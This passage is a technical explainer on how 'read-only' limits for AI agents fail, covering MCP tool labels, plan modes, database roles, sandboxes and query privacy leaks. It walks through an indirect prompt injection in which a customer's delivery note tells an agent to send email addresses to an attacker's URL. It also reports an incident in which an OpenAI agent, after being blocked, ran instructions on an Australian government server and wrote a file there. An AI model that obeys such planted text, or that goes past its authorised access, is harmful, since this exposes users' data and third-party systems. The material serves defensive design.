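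Kubernetes administrators routinely gave monitoring tools "get" permission on nodes/proxy because it looked like the minimum a tool needs to read measurements. In January 2026, a security researcher showed publicly that this permission also lets its holder run commands in any container on the node. Kubernetes attributes this to WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections that stay open. These connections start with a GET request, so the kubelet checked only for "get" permission before opening them, and not for the "create" permission that running a command should require.

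The researcher had reported the problem privately in November 2025. The Kubernetes security team replied that the system was working as intended and declined to patch it. A patch would have had to identify the command addresses in two components and require two permissions for one request, which the team considered fragile and possibly incomplete. The team preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they would no longer need nodes/proxy. The documentation now warns that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission".

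The researcher objected that Kubernetes had already fixed the same mistake in its central server. Since version 1.35, that server has required "create" permission to run commands in a container, even if the connection starts with a GET. The kubelet had no such check for the same operation. The researcher also argued that the narrower permissions would leave the old one as powerful as before.

The design proposal for those permissions, Kubernetes' *KEP-2862*, dates from July 2024, well before the report. The feature became permanent in version 1.36 in April 2026. Administrators can now let a tool list the containers on a node, or check the node's health and settings, without giving it nodes/proxy. Measurements and logs also have their own permissions. If a tool lacks the specific permission for one of the newly separated addresses, the kubelet checks for nodes/proxy instead, so existing tools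 keep working.

The researcher was right that this leaves the mismatch in place. A monitoring tool that keeps its old permission can still run commands, and the Kubernetes project acknowledges that dozens of widely used installation packages grant that permission by default. Unlike a patch, the security team's approach limits a tool to reading measurements, so the tool has no command access to abuse, whatever protocol it uses. But this protects only the systems whose administrators switch to the narrower permission. The project expects tool makers to update their packages and may eventually retire nodes/proxy for monitoring.

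The 2005 deletions happened because a correctly behaving client relied on badly built websites. In the Kubernetes case, the server was at fault because it treated the request method as proof of what the client would do next. A developer could make the same mistake by giving an agent "get" permissions for its exploration phase and assuming that it can therefore only read.

### What an agent can infer from a GET

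When the migration agent opens the vendor's documentation with a GET request, it can infer that it is not requesting any change on the vendor's server. If the connection drops, it can request the page again. If the server does something unexpected, the server's owner is responsible under the HTTP standard.

Under the standard, clients are not responsible for effects they did not request. This excuse is weaker for an agent than for the accelerator, which followed links without understanding them. A language model can read the words "Cancel my subscription" on a link, so if the agent follows it anyway, its user can hardly claim that it only asked for a page. The same ability makes an agent potentially safer than older software, since it can skip such a link or ask the user first.

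The agent cannot assume that a GET request will change nothing. The likelihood of a change depends on who built the site and what authority the request carries. A request to the vendor's public documentation can do little damage to the shop, particularly if the agent is not logged in. Opening an administration page for the shop's own database with the developer's login is riskier, because an old "restart" link there might still act on a GET. Logging out removes much of this danger but does not help with unsubscribe links. Those addresses identify the subscriber and the list, so anyone who opens one may be able to act on the subscriber's behalf. An agent searching a mailbox for background should therefore not open every link it finds.

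An operation that starts with a GET may not end with the response, because the request can open a longer connection, such as a WebSocket. A harness that allows only safe methods therefore has to refuse such requests or check what passes through the connection. A GET can also send information out, because the agent may write private data into the URL.

Conversely, a POST request may have no side effects, as when it only submits a long search query. A harness can sort such requests correctly only if it has information about what the particular service does with them. Toolmakers often provide this information by labeling an agent's tools as read-only.

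## Read-only labels on agent tools

An MCP server describes each tool to an agent's harness before the agent uses any of them. The description gives the tool's name, its inputs and a short explanation in plain language. Since March 2025 it can also include labels, which MCP calls annotations, and one marks a tool as read-only. A harness could run tools labelled read-only immediately and ask the user about everything else, much as it might with HTTP's safe methods. But the server's developer chooses these labels, whereas an HTTP request's method is chosen by the client, and MCP does not check the labels against the tool's code.

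### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol's schema defines four optional labels for a tool's behaviour. The last column of the table gives examples from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog. The client is the part of the harness that talks to the server.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client may do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
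| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. In the migration example, a tool that can only run `SELECT` queries on the production database would be read-only, but one that copies orders into the new system would not. The copying tool's author could set `destructiveHint` to false, because the tool only adds records, but should leave `idempotentHint` false if a second run would duplicate every order.

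If a server provides no labels, the client should assume by default that the tool can change things, perhaps destructively, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool interacts with the outside world.

The schema does not define a tool's "environment", so it is unclear which state variables `readOnlyHint` covers. Two honest developers could label the same lookup tool differently if it logs or bills each query.

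### The dispute over untrusted labels

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and a malicious author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even one that only sets the tool's display title.

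According to the Model Context Protocol post, the specification settled on a compromise. Every label is a hint, clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how far to rely on them based on whose server they come from. The current version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), still requires clients to consider labels untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

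For untrusted servers, Hosmer's position is hard to fault, and the cautious defaults make it stronger. They are already set for the worst case, so relying on a label that differs from them can only make a client less careful. For trusted servers, the modest answer to Spahr-Summers's question is that the labels save the client's developers from keeping their own list of which tools only read.

The compromise depends on clients distinguishing trusted servers from untrusted ones. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. But someone who installs a weather server to get forecasts has probably not considered whether its author labels tools accurately.

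A label can fail to protect the user because it is missing, because it is false, or because it is true but the danger comes from using several tools together.

### Missing labels

If a client follows the cautious defaults, a missing label makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use but no less safe, because the agent has to ask before each call, even for harmless lookups.

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 give very different figures for how often labels are missing. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July and requested a list of tools from all 9,234 servers with an internet address. The 4,838 servers that returned at least one tool listed 98,291 tools in total, and 26.0% of those tools had none of the four hints.

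Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew a random sample in August of 400 servers that people install and run on their own computers. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no labels.

One publisher accounts for about two thirds of the gap. It supplied 45.0% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census and set all four hints on each. Without its tools, the unlabelled share of the census rises to 47.2%. The rest of the gap may reflect a real difference between hosted and locally installed servers, but it could also be chance. Every server in Afsar's sample labelled either all of its tools or none, so the largest, with 300 tools, could by itself move the overall figure by 11 percentage points.

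A developer who installs a handful of servers may care more about how many servers lack labels than how many tools do. In Afsar's sample, 122 of the 194 servers with any tools had no labels. Popular servers probably label more of their tools, since Afsar found that 41.5% of tools were unlabelled in a hand-picked group of reference and community servers. Even MCP's example server, which shows developers how to use the protocol, had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

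The cautious defaults also offer no protection if the client never asks for approval. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers, relying on a language model for most of the classification. Only 37.2% make the agent wait for a person's approval before a tool runs, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. In most of the others, the model can call any enabled tool, whatever its labels.

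### False labels

Both surveys of labels recorded what servers declared, without checking whether it was true. A label can become false by accident, for example if a developer adds a search history to a lookup tool and forgets to update the label.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the descriptions that a model sees when it chooses a tool. A program extracts the code behind each tool and prompts a language model to judge whether the code and the description agree. It then prompts the model with the opposite question, whether they conflict, because models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed. If the two answers contradict each other, a third step decides between them.

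The program found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools. As an example, Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that appears to be a simple query, but whose code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm by these side effects.

This figure doesn't measure how often read-only labels are false. Most of the mismatches were about what a tool can do, especially tools that do less than their descriptions claim, and undeclared side effects made up a smaller share. Shi and colleagues also tested the written descriptions, not the four hints. The weather tool's author might have left the side effects out of the description but correctly avoided labelling the tool read-only. Measuring how often `readOnlyHint` is wrong would require a similar comparison on the tools that carry it. Still, the study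 makes it unlikely that authors' accounts of their own tools are accurate enough to rely on without checking.

### Truthful labels on an unsafe combination

Suppose every label in the migration example is accurate. The agent has one tool that runs `SELECT` queries on the production database and another that fetches web pages. Both are read-only, and the harness lets both run without approval.

The orders table includes delivery notes that customers type at checkout. An attacker has placed an order and used the note to tell AI agents to open a certain web page with recent customers' email addresses added to the end of the URL. The agent reads the note while checking for incomplete orders and treats it as an instruction, which makes this an indirect prompt injection. It looks up the email addresses with the first tool and requests the page with the second. The attacker can then read the addresses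 in the website's log.

The agent has not changed the database or any file on the developer's computer, so both labels are still true. The leak required both tools, because the agent got the addresses through the database tool and sent them to the attacker through the web tool. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

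`openWorldHint` helps only a little here. It gives the client a reason to inspect what the web tool returns, but the attacker's note came from the shop's own database, and the developer of the database tool could reasonably label it as closed. Users also combine tools from several servers in one session, as the Model Context Protocol post points out, so the developer of one server can't know which other tools an agent will have.

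### Labels as input to a policy

The harness has a record of which tools the agent has and which it has already used, so it can use the labels as one input to rules about the whole session. One such rule, from the Model Context Protocol post, blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. Under that rule, the migration agent could read the vendor's documentation and then query the database. If it then tried to open another web page, the harness would block the request, whether or not the model had detected the attack. But none of the four hints indicates that a tool returns private data, so the company would have to configure the harness to treat its database as a source of private data.

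The post also distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a label is useful only when it is true, its users need a contract, which belongs in the permissions, the network controls or the program that runs the tool. This is a good test, and the most common use of `readOnlyHint` does badly on it, because a harness that skips approval for tools labelled read-only depends entirely on the label being true. Skipping approval is reasonable if the company wrote the server itself and has checked the code, but then the safety comes from the company's own checking.

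### Training small models to use effect labels

A harness can apply its rules without showing the labels to the model, but a model that sees them might also choose its calls more carefully. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this idea in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (October 2026), using open models with at most 4 billion parameters.

Researchers built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool's effect is labeled pure, read, write or destructive. A pure tool only computes something from its inputs, and a destructive one does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The model's instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. A checking program replays each run and uses the labels to find calls that broke this rule.

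Kovalenko and Redchych trained the models on correct runs from the office and on public examples of tool use. They then tested them in the office and in an online shop with 17 tools that did not appear in training. Their main model was Qwen3-4B.

In the office, the original model completed 53% of the tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training, it completed 99% and made no such calls. In the shop, a version trained on cleaned-up data raised success from 74% to 83%, but payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model had apparently learned to ask before using tools with particular names, and didn't recognise that the new tools had the same kind of effect. It had no direct way to tell, because the training had never shown it the declared effects.

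They therefore trained another version with the effects written into the tool descriptions, in the style of MCP's labels. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model could not rely on names. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. This drop could be chance, and 19 is still well above the original model's 7.

The training also made the models worse at changing delivery addresses, which an agent can do safely only after reading the order. The original model succeeded at 88% of these tasks, but the trained versions succeeded at 38% to 45% because they skipped the read. The training examples favoured short runs without unnecessary calls, which may have taught the models to explore too little.

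The results are weak evidence about larger models. Zhang's reminders helped recent models far more than GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable model may make better use of the same label. Kovalenko and Redchych also used requests built from templates and a scripted user who agreed to every proposal it recognised. Most of the trained versions came from a single training run. The version with labels also had renamed tools, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Every label in the simulation was true, which made the test easier than real use would be. For small models at least, writing a label into the tool description is a poor substitute for having the harness act on it.

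### Proposals for richer labels

The four hints describe a tool as a whole, but a tool that runs any SQL command may retrieve rows in one call and delete them in the next. Its author therefore cannot truthfully label it read-only. The Model Context Protocol proposal *SEP-1862* would let a client check which labels apply to a particular call before making it. The client could then let a `SELECT` query through and ask the user about a deletion.

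A related proposal, SEP-1913, from developers at GitHub and OpenAI, would label data in the results of a call as private, sensitive or from an outside source. The labels would stay with the data as the agent worked. In the shop example, the harness could detect that the agent held private customer data and block the request to the attacker's page. If the server also labeled customers' delivery notes as outside text, the harness would get an earlier warning.

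In April 2026, MCP contributors set up an interest group to consider these and other proposals. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol, allows it to make recommendations but not to change the specification. Both proposals were still drafts then, and neither appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision of the specification.

Under both proposals, the server would still supply the labels, so a server that can falsely label a deletion tool as read-only could also label private data as public.

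## Read-only modes in coding agents and databases

A harness has to rely on what an outside MCP server's author says about each tool. It has more control over the tools it runs itself, such as the file editor and the shell.

Suppose the migration agent finds a wrong setting in the configuration file while exploring and tries to correct it. The harness may have instructed the model not to edit anything, in which case the file is safe only if the model complies. The harness may instead check each tool call and refuse the edit, which works if it can identify the call as an edit. Or the agent may be unable to write to the file, because the harness offers no editing tool or the operating system rejects the change. Products that advertise a read-only mode use all of these methods, often together, and their strength varies greatly.

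### What plan modes enforce

Plan mode in Claude Code relied mostly on instructions to the model when the programmer Ronacher examined it in December 2025 (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*). Switching it on added a fairly short text to the model's context, with instructions that it "MUST NOT make any edits" except to the plan file, or run any tool that was not read-only. The harness repeated reminders during the session. The file-editing tool stayed available, and the agent used it to write its plan. Ronacher had assumed that the tools themselves became read-only, but found little besides the instructions that kept the agent from editing other files.

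Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts are a separate safeguard. If a user reviews every edit, a model that ignores the plan-mode instruction still has to ask before it changes a file. Ronacher usually gives the agent every permission in advance, and for people who do that, the instruction may be the only safeguard. Anthropic updates Claude Code often, so the details may well have changed since.

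Instructions offer some protection, since current models follow most of them. Zhang's time-travel experiment also gives some support for the repeated reminders, because a reminder beside every record prevented most of the harmful reads that a single rule had not. But an instruction gives no protection when the model incorrectly predicts what a command will do, or when text from a web page leads it to do something else.

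AgentScope, a framework for building agents, enforces its plan mode in the harness. While the mode is on, the harness allows only read-only tools and four others, which enter the mode, leave it, write the plan and keep a to-do list. It rejects any other call and returns a note explaining why. The plan has its own writing tool because the general one would let the model write anywhere. A person must confirm before the agent leaves plan mode. In unattended runs, developers can choose a setting that refuses every request for confirmation, whereas Gemini CLI automatically approves leaving plan mode.

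The shell is harder to handle because one tool runs both `cat`, which prints a file, and `rm`, which deletes one. AgentScope checks only the tool's name, so it can't distinguish the two and blocks the whole shell by default. Developers can allow the shell if this is too restrictive. The harness then adds an instruction to use it only for reading and continues to block the file-editing tools. Preventing edits through the shell now depends on the model following that instruction. AgentScope describes this guarantee as softer and recommends a sandbox alongside it.

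AgentScope also documents that when an agent in plan mode starts a sub-agent to handle part of a job, the sub-agent does not automatically inherit the restriction. If the migration agent asks a sub-agent with a full set of tools to study the orders code, the sub-agent can edit that code even though its parent cannot. Developers can prevent this by giving the sub-agent only reading tools or by switching on its own plan mode, and AgentScope says a future release will make inheritance automatic. OPENDEV avoids the problem because its separate planning agent has only reading tools from the start.

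Other products have gaps in different places. In late 2025, Continue's *What is Plan mode?* described a mode stricter than Claude Code's, which removed the editing tools and barred terminal commands. Yet it allowed every MCP tool, including any that could send an email or change a database. The page still said that the agent could look around "without risk". Snowflake limits sub-agents in its plan mode to read-only research and permits only read-only shell commands. Its examples of these commands include `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them.

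### Why a command's name does not settle what it does

`find . -name "*.log"` lists log files, but adding `-delete` removes them. Similarly, `git log` normally prints to the screen, but with `--output` it writes to a file and replaces any existing contents. A filter that approves commands by their first word allows all four uses. To block the two that change files, it also has to check the arguments against a list of each program's read-only arguments.

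Some programs write even without special arguments. `git status` reports which files have changed since the last recorded version. To save time, Git keeps an index, a file that stores details such as each file's size and modification time. By default, `git status` refreshes the index and writes the new version to disk, leaving the project's own files unchanged. However, Git locks the index while it writes, and another Git command that needs the lock then can fail. An agent that checks the status every few seconds could therefore cause a colleague's commit in the same folder to fail. The `--no-optional-locks` option skips the refresh.

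Configuration files can change what a command does without changing its text. For example, a user can set Git to compare files with an outside program, such as one that displays spreadsheets, and `git diff` then runs that program. The same command may therefore start different software on two computers, and a harness that checks only the command's text cannot detect the difference.

Tests are the most practical difficulty. A developer planning the shop's migration would want to know whether the existing tests pass, but running them means running the project's code. Even listing the tests with pytest, a common Python test program, imports the test files, which executes their top-level statements. If one of those statements empties the database's orders table to prepare for testing, listing the tests empties the table. This is usually harmless because the table is in a test database, but if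 the computer's settings point to the production database, the shop loses its orders.

Snowflake assigns tests and deployment to its ordinary agent mode and excludes builds and installations from plan mode. The rule is cautious and easy to apply, but the agent has to write its plan without knowing whether the tests pass. It could find out by running them in a copy of the project that has no access to production.

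Shell syntax also makes commands hard to filter. The symbol `>` sends a command's output to a file, so `cat a > b` overwrites `b` even though `cat` only reads. Other symbols join commands or insert the output of one into another. The filter has to interpret all of this exactly as the shell does, because any difference may let through a command that the filter has misclassified. In 2025 Anthropic published several security advisories for Claude Code versions whose checks let some commands run without the required approval, and it fixed the flaws in later releases.

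A filter is most dependable if it permits a short list of known commands with known arguments and prompts the user to approve everything else. Its mistakes are then mostly unnecessary prompts. This is a reasonable way to spare users from repeatedly approving commands like `ls`. It is a weaker basis for guaranteeing that nothing will change, because a program's behaviour also depends on settings and code that the filter has not examined.

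### Read-only access in PostgreSQL

A database can examine a statement more closely than a harness can, because the database executes it. Suppose the shop's production database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system.

A `SELECT` statement can change data if it calls a function that does. For example, PostgreSQL can number new orders with a sequence, a counter that supplies the next number on request. An agent checking the current order number might run `SELECT nextval('order_number')`, which returns the next number but also uses it up, so the next customer's order skips one. Meyer's counter function has the same fault, because calling it to read the count also changes the count. PostgreSQL never rolls back a sequence, even when the transaction is undone, because otherwise, if two customers ordered at the same moment, one would have to wait for the other.

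A gap in the order numbers is usually trivial, though an accountant may ask about it. `EXPLAIN` can have more serious side effects. It shows how the database would carry out a statement, normally without running it, and agents have good reason to use it when they investigate slow queries. But `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement to time it, so `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` deletes the rows.

PostgreSQL offers a direct remedy for both. A client can declare a transaction, a group of statements that succeed or fail together, read-only. PostgreSQL then refuses to insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, to create, alter or drop anything, or to change permissions. It also refuses `nextval` on an ordinary sequence and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on any forbidden statement. The check applies when a statement executes, so it also blocks a deletion hidden inside a function, which a harness could hardly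 do by reading the text of a query.

PostgreSQL's manual describes read-only transactions as a high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk. A large sort may fill temporary files, and the agent may write to temporary tables that already exist in its session. The agent can also call functions that act on the server without changing its tables. For example, `pg_terminate_backend` ends another program's connection, such as a checkout service's, if the agent's login has permission. A login with high privileges can also copy a table's contents into a file on the server.

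The read-only restriction applies only to the transaction, so an agent that can send arbitrary statements can end a read-only transaction and begin an ordinary one. An administrator can make read-only the default for a login, but the agent can switch that default off during its session. Either the harness must control the transaction and accept one query at a time, or the agent needs a login without write permission.

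PostgreSQL calls such a login a role. The administrator can create a role for exploration and grant it only the right to run `SELECT` on certain tables or columns, so that the agent can count orders without being able to read email addresses. The agent cannot grant itself more rights, but it may still be able to change the database. PostgreSQL functions can be set to run with their owner's rights, and by default every role may call a new function. If a colleague wrote such a function to delete old orders, the agent can call it and delete them, even though its role can only read tables. Until version 15, released in 2022, PostgreSQL also let every role create tables in a shared area by default, and databases upgraded from earlier versions may still allow this.

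The two protections cover different cases. The table applies to an agent role with `SELECT` on the orders table and no other rights beyond PostgreSQL's defaults, and to a read-only transaction that uses the developer's full login.

| What the agent attempts | Read-only transaction | Restricted role |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders directly | Refused | Refused |
| Advance the order-number sequence | Refused | Refused |
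| Call a function that deletes orders with its owner's rights | Refused | Succeeds |
| Read the customers table | Succeeds | Refused |
| Run a count that takes an hour | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Using both together costs little, and a company that lets agents explore its production database has few good reasons not to.

The last row describes an effect that neither protection addresses. Every `SELECT` takes a weak lock on the table it reads. Other people can still read and add orders, but nobody can restructure the table until the transaction ends. Suppose a colleague runs `ALTER TABLE` to add a column during the agent's long count. The colleague's command waits for the agent, and new queries on the table, including the checkout's, wait behind that command because its lock conflicts with theirs. Customers can't place orders until the count finishes, although the agent only read the table and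 adding the column would normally have taken a fraction of a second.

The lock lasts until the end of the transaction, not just the query, so an agent can hold it for longer than ordinary programs usually do. If a harness leaves the transaction open while the model processes the result, the table stays locked for as long as the model takes. An open transaction can also delay PostgreSQL's routine cleaning, which removes old versions of rows only when no transaction might still need them. A harness should therefore close each transaction as soon as the rows arrive. PostgreSQL can also cancel statements that run too long and disconnect sessions that sit idle inside a transaction. As with the read-only default, a session can change these limits, so they work better against accidents than against an agent that changes them to finish its query.

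### Read-only mounts and sandboxes

An operating system can block writes to files regardless of which program attempts them. For example, an administrator can mount the shop's repository (attach it to the computer's file system) as read-only. Linux then rejects any attempt to create, change or delete a file through that mount, whether it comes from an editing tool, a test or the `-delete` option of `find`. The harness therefore no longer has to work out what each command means. `git status` still gives the right answer, because refreshing the index is optional. Some tests fail because they need to write temporary files, and the usual solution is to give them a separate writable folder.

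A read-only mount protects only the files inside it. The agent may still be able to write to the user's home folder, for example, where many programs keep their settings. Even inside the mount, a program can send messages through a socket, a special file that connects it to another running program. Docker, which runs software in containers, accepts commands through such a socket. Mounting the socket read-only prevents a program from deleting it but not from using it to start or stop containers. The operating system may also write to a disk that it mounts read-only. For instance, when Linux mounts a disk with the common ext3 or ext4 file system after a crash, it may finish interrupted writes.

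A sandbox attaches the rules to a running program instead of a folder. On Linux, a program can use a feature called Landlock to limit its file system access to reading certain folders. Every program it starts afterwards inherits the restriction, and none of them can lift it. AgentScope's plan mode lacks this property for sub-agents. A sub-agent's shell commands would have the same limits as its parent's if the harness ran them inside the same sandbox.

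Sandboxes have exceptions too. Through 2025, Landlock could not stop a program from changing a file's permissions or timestamps if the user running it had the right to change them. A developer who needs that protection has to combine Landlock with a read-only mount or another mechanism. If an MCP server runs outside the agent's sandbox, the agent can also request changes through the server that it could not make itself.

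More important for the migration example, a sandbox restricts what happens on the developer's computer, but the production database is on another one. If the sandbox lets the agent connect to the database, the agent can send a `DELETE` statement as easily as a `SELECT`. Blocking the network would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't query the orders or read the vendor's documentation. The company can protect its files with a mount or a sandbox and its database with a restricted role, but only the vendor can determine what a request to the vendor's website can change.

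### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into parts of an Australian government server that were not meant to be public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces statistics on the national health insurance scheme.

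OpenAI gave its fullest account in an email on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. It said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

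The government made the incident public two weeks later. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported from the government's announcement that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had looked for alternatives after the site blocked it, and had "engaged in writing files as well to the internal server". OpenAI's public statement at the time mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) therefore called the claim about writing files the most serious-sounding part of the story and the least independently supported.

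*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) offers a more innocent explanation. Archived copies of the site show that its own code directed visitors to an entrance that required no login. The site also saved an image in a temporary folder each time someone requested a chart, and the files that Albanese mentioned might have been such images. If so, the agent would have written to the server just by requesting a chart, much as a `SELECT` query adds a line to a log.

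This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, describes a test file that the model created and read back, and ordinary charts don't produce such a file. By OpenAI's own account, then, the agent wrote at least one file, and Albanese was right on the main point. He spoke of "files", however, and it remains unclear whether there were others or whether some of them were chart images. The email also weakens the suggestion that the agent simply used the site as its owners had built it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, weakens it too, because it accepts that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

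The agent did not need unusual skill or a malicious task. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Martin cites an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found that agents it linked to OpenAI used attack techniques against several other sites in May and June while attempting mundane data retrieval. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

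The government has since reviewed its response. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The findings appear in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review finds that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, and that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and poorly suited to this kind of incident. It concludes that the lack of preparation the incident exposed was more significant than the immediate damage, and that more incidents should be expected.

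The usual controls on an exploration phase would have done little to prevent the write. A read-only mount would have protected OpenAI's files but not the portal. A list of approved websites might well have included the portal, since a public source of health statistics is an obvious place to research medical spending. A filter on outgoing requests would have had to recognise that a request to a reporting page contained instructions for the server. Services Australia was better placed to prevent the write, by repairing or retiring the old software that accepted those instructions. PM&C accordingly urges agencies to reduce outdated technology and connect fewer systems to the internet.

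## What a request reveals to others

A sandbox or a restricted database role limits what a read can change, but does little to limit what it reveals to other people. The argument for letting reads through also depends on reads revealing nothing to outsiders. This is false for remote reads, because the agent has to send a request, and whoever receives it learns something from it.

When the migration agent opens the vendor's page on importing large tables, the vendor's server receives the page's address, the time and the network address of the developer's office. If the agent found the page through a search engine, the search company has the query too. A salesperson who looked through the vendor's logs could work out that a particular shop is thinking of switching and has a lot of data to move. Reading the page therefore has a side effect relative to the vendor, although it changes nothing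 the shop owns.

Even reading a local file may send its contents off the computer. Many agents use a model that runs on its maker's servers, and the harness sends the text of each file the agent reads there as part of the next prompt. Companies can cover this in a contract with the model's maker and treat the maker as an insider. Websites, search engines and internet providers usually have no such contract with the user.

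### Leaks without an attacker

A developer who researched the migration by hand would reveal much the same information. But an agent may write its search queries just after reading confidential files, and it tends to make many more requests than a person.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much research agents reveal through their searches. They wrote 1,001 chains of questions, most of which draw on both the internal documents of invented companies and public web pages. Each answer forms part of the next question. For example, an agent may have to learn from an internal file that online traffic at the retailer Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020, and then search the web for something else that was 15%. A second model, acting as an eavesdropper, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out private facts about the company.

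In this example, two early searches mention Lee's Market and its traffic growth, and a later one contains the figure 15%. No single query states the private fact, but an eavesdropper can infer it by combining them, which is called the mosaic effect. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. A leak means that the eavesdropper got at least one private fact wholly or partly right.

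| Version of the agent | Chains solved | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the task | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the task and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Same privacy training, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Telling the original model to protect private information lowered leaks only to 25.5%, mostly because the model searched less. Privacy training cut the share of searches that named the company from 42.9% to 16.8%, even though the trained model searched more than the original.

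The absolute rates are weak evidence about commercial research agents, because the chains force agents to carry private facts into their searches and the eavesdropper sees every query. A stronger eavesdropper, Claude Opus 4.7, also found more leaks, including in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs on a smaller test set. The comparison between versions is more informative, because they ranked in the same order when Opus was the eavesdropper. Training an agent only to find answers apparently also makes it put more of what it knows into its queries.

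An agent can also reveal personal details without typing them. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents requests mixed with personal details that the task didn't require. In one example, a recently divorced user wants affordable glucose test strips. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a filter for divorced people. In 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, agents revealed irrelevant details five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through text. Instructions to be careful did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand worked better and also raised task success by up to 17.9%. The model that counted the leaks had a list of the private details, so it may have counted hints that a real shop would miss.

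Encryption normally hides a page's contents and full address, but an internet provider can often still see the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested what an eavesdropper could infer from only the domains, the timing of the visits and the amount of data. Research agents are easy targets because they visit 70 to 140 domains per question. The eavesdropper runs a similar agent on public questions and records which domains it visits. The eavesdropper then gives a language model a few of these records as examples, and the model guesses the victim's question from the list of domains the victim's agent visited.

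In the main test, the guesses scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the question's purpose but only 0.52 for matching the particular things it asked about. An internet provider could therefore infer that someone is researching treatments for depression more reliably than it could infer which drug they have in mind. The scores are rough because each dataset had only 20 test questions. Decoy questions and other countermeasures made the attack only 29% less effective on average.

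### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can learn far more than these passive observers by getting the agent to put private data into a request. The false delivery note in the shop's orders table did this with customers' email addresses. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The attacker's server can return an ordinary page, and the agent may then finish its task normally.

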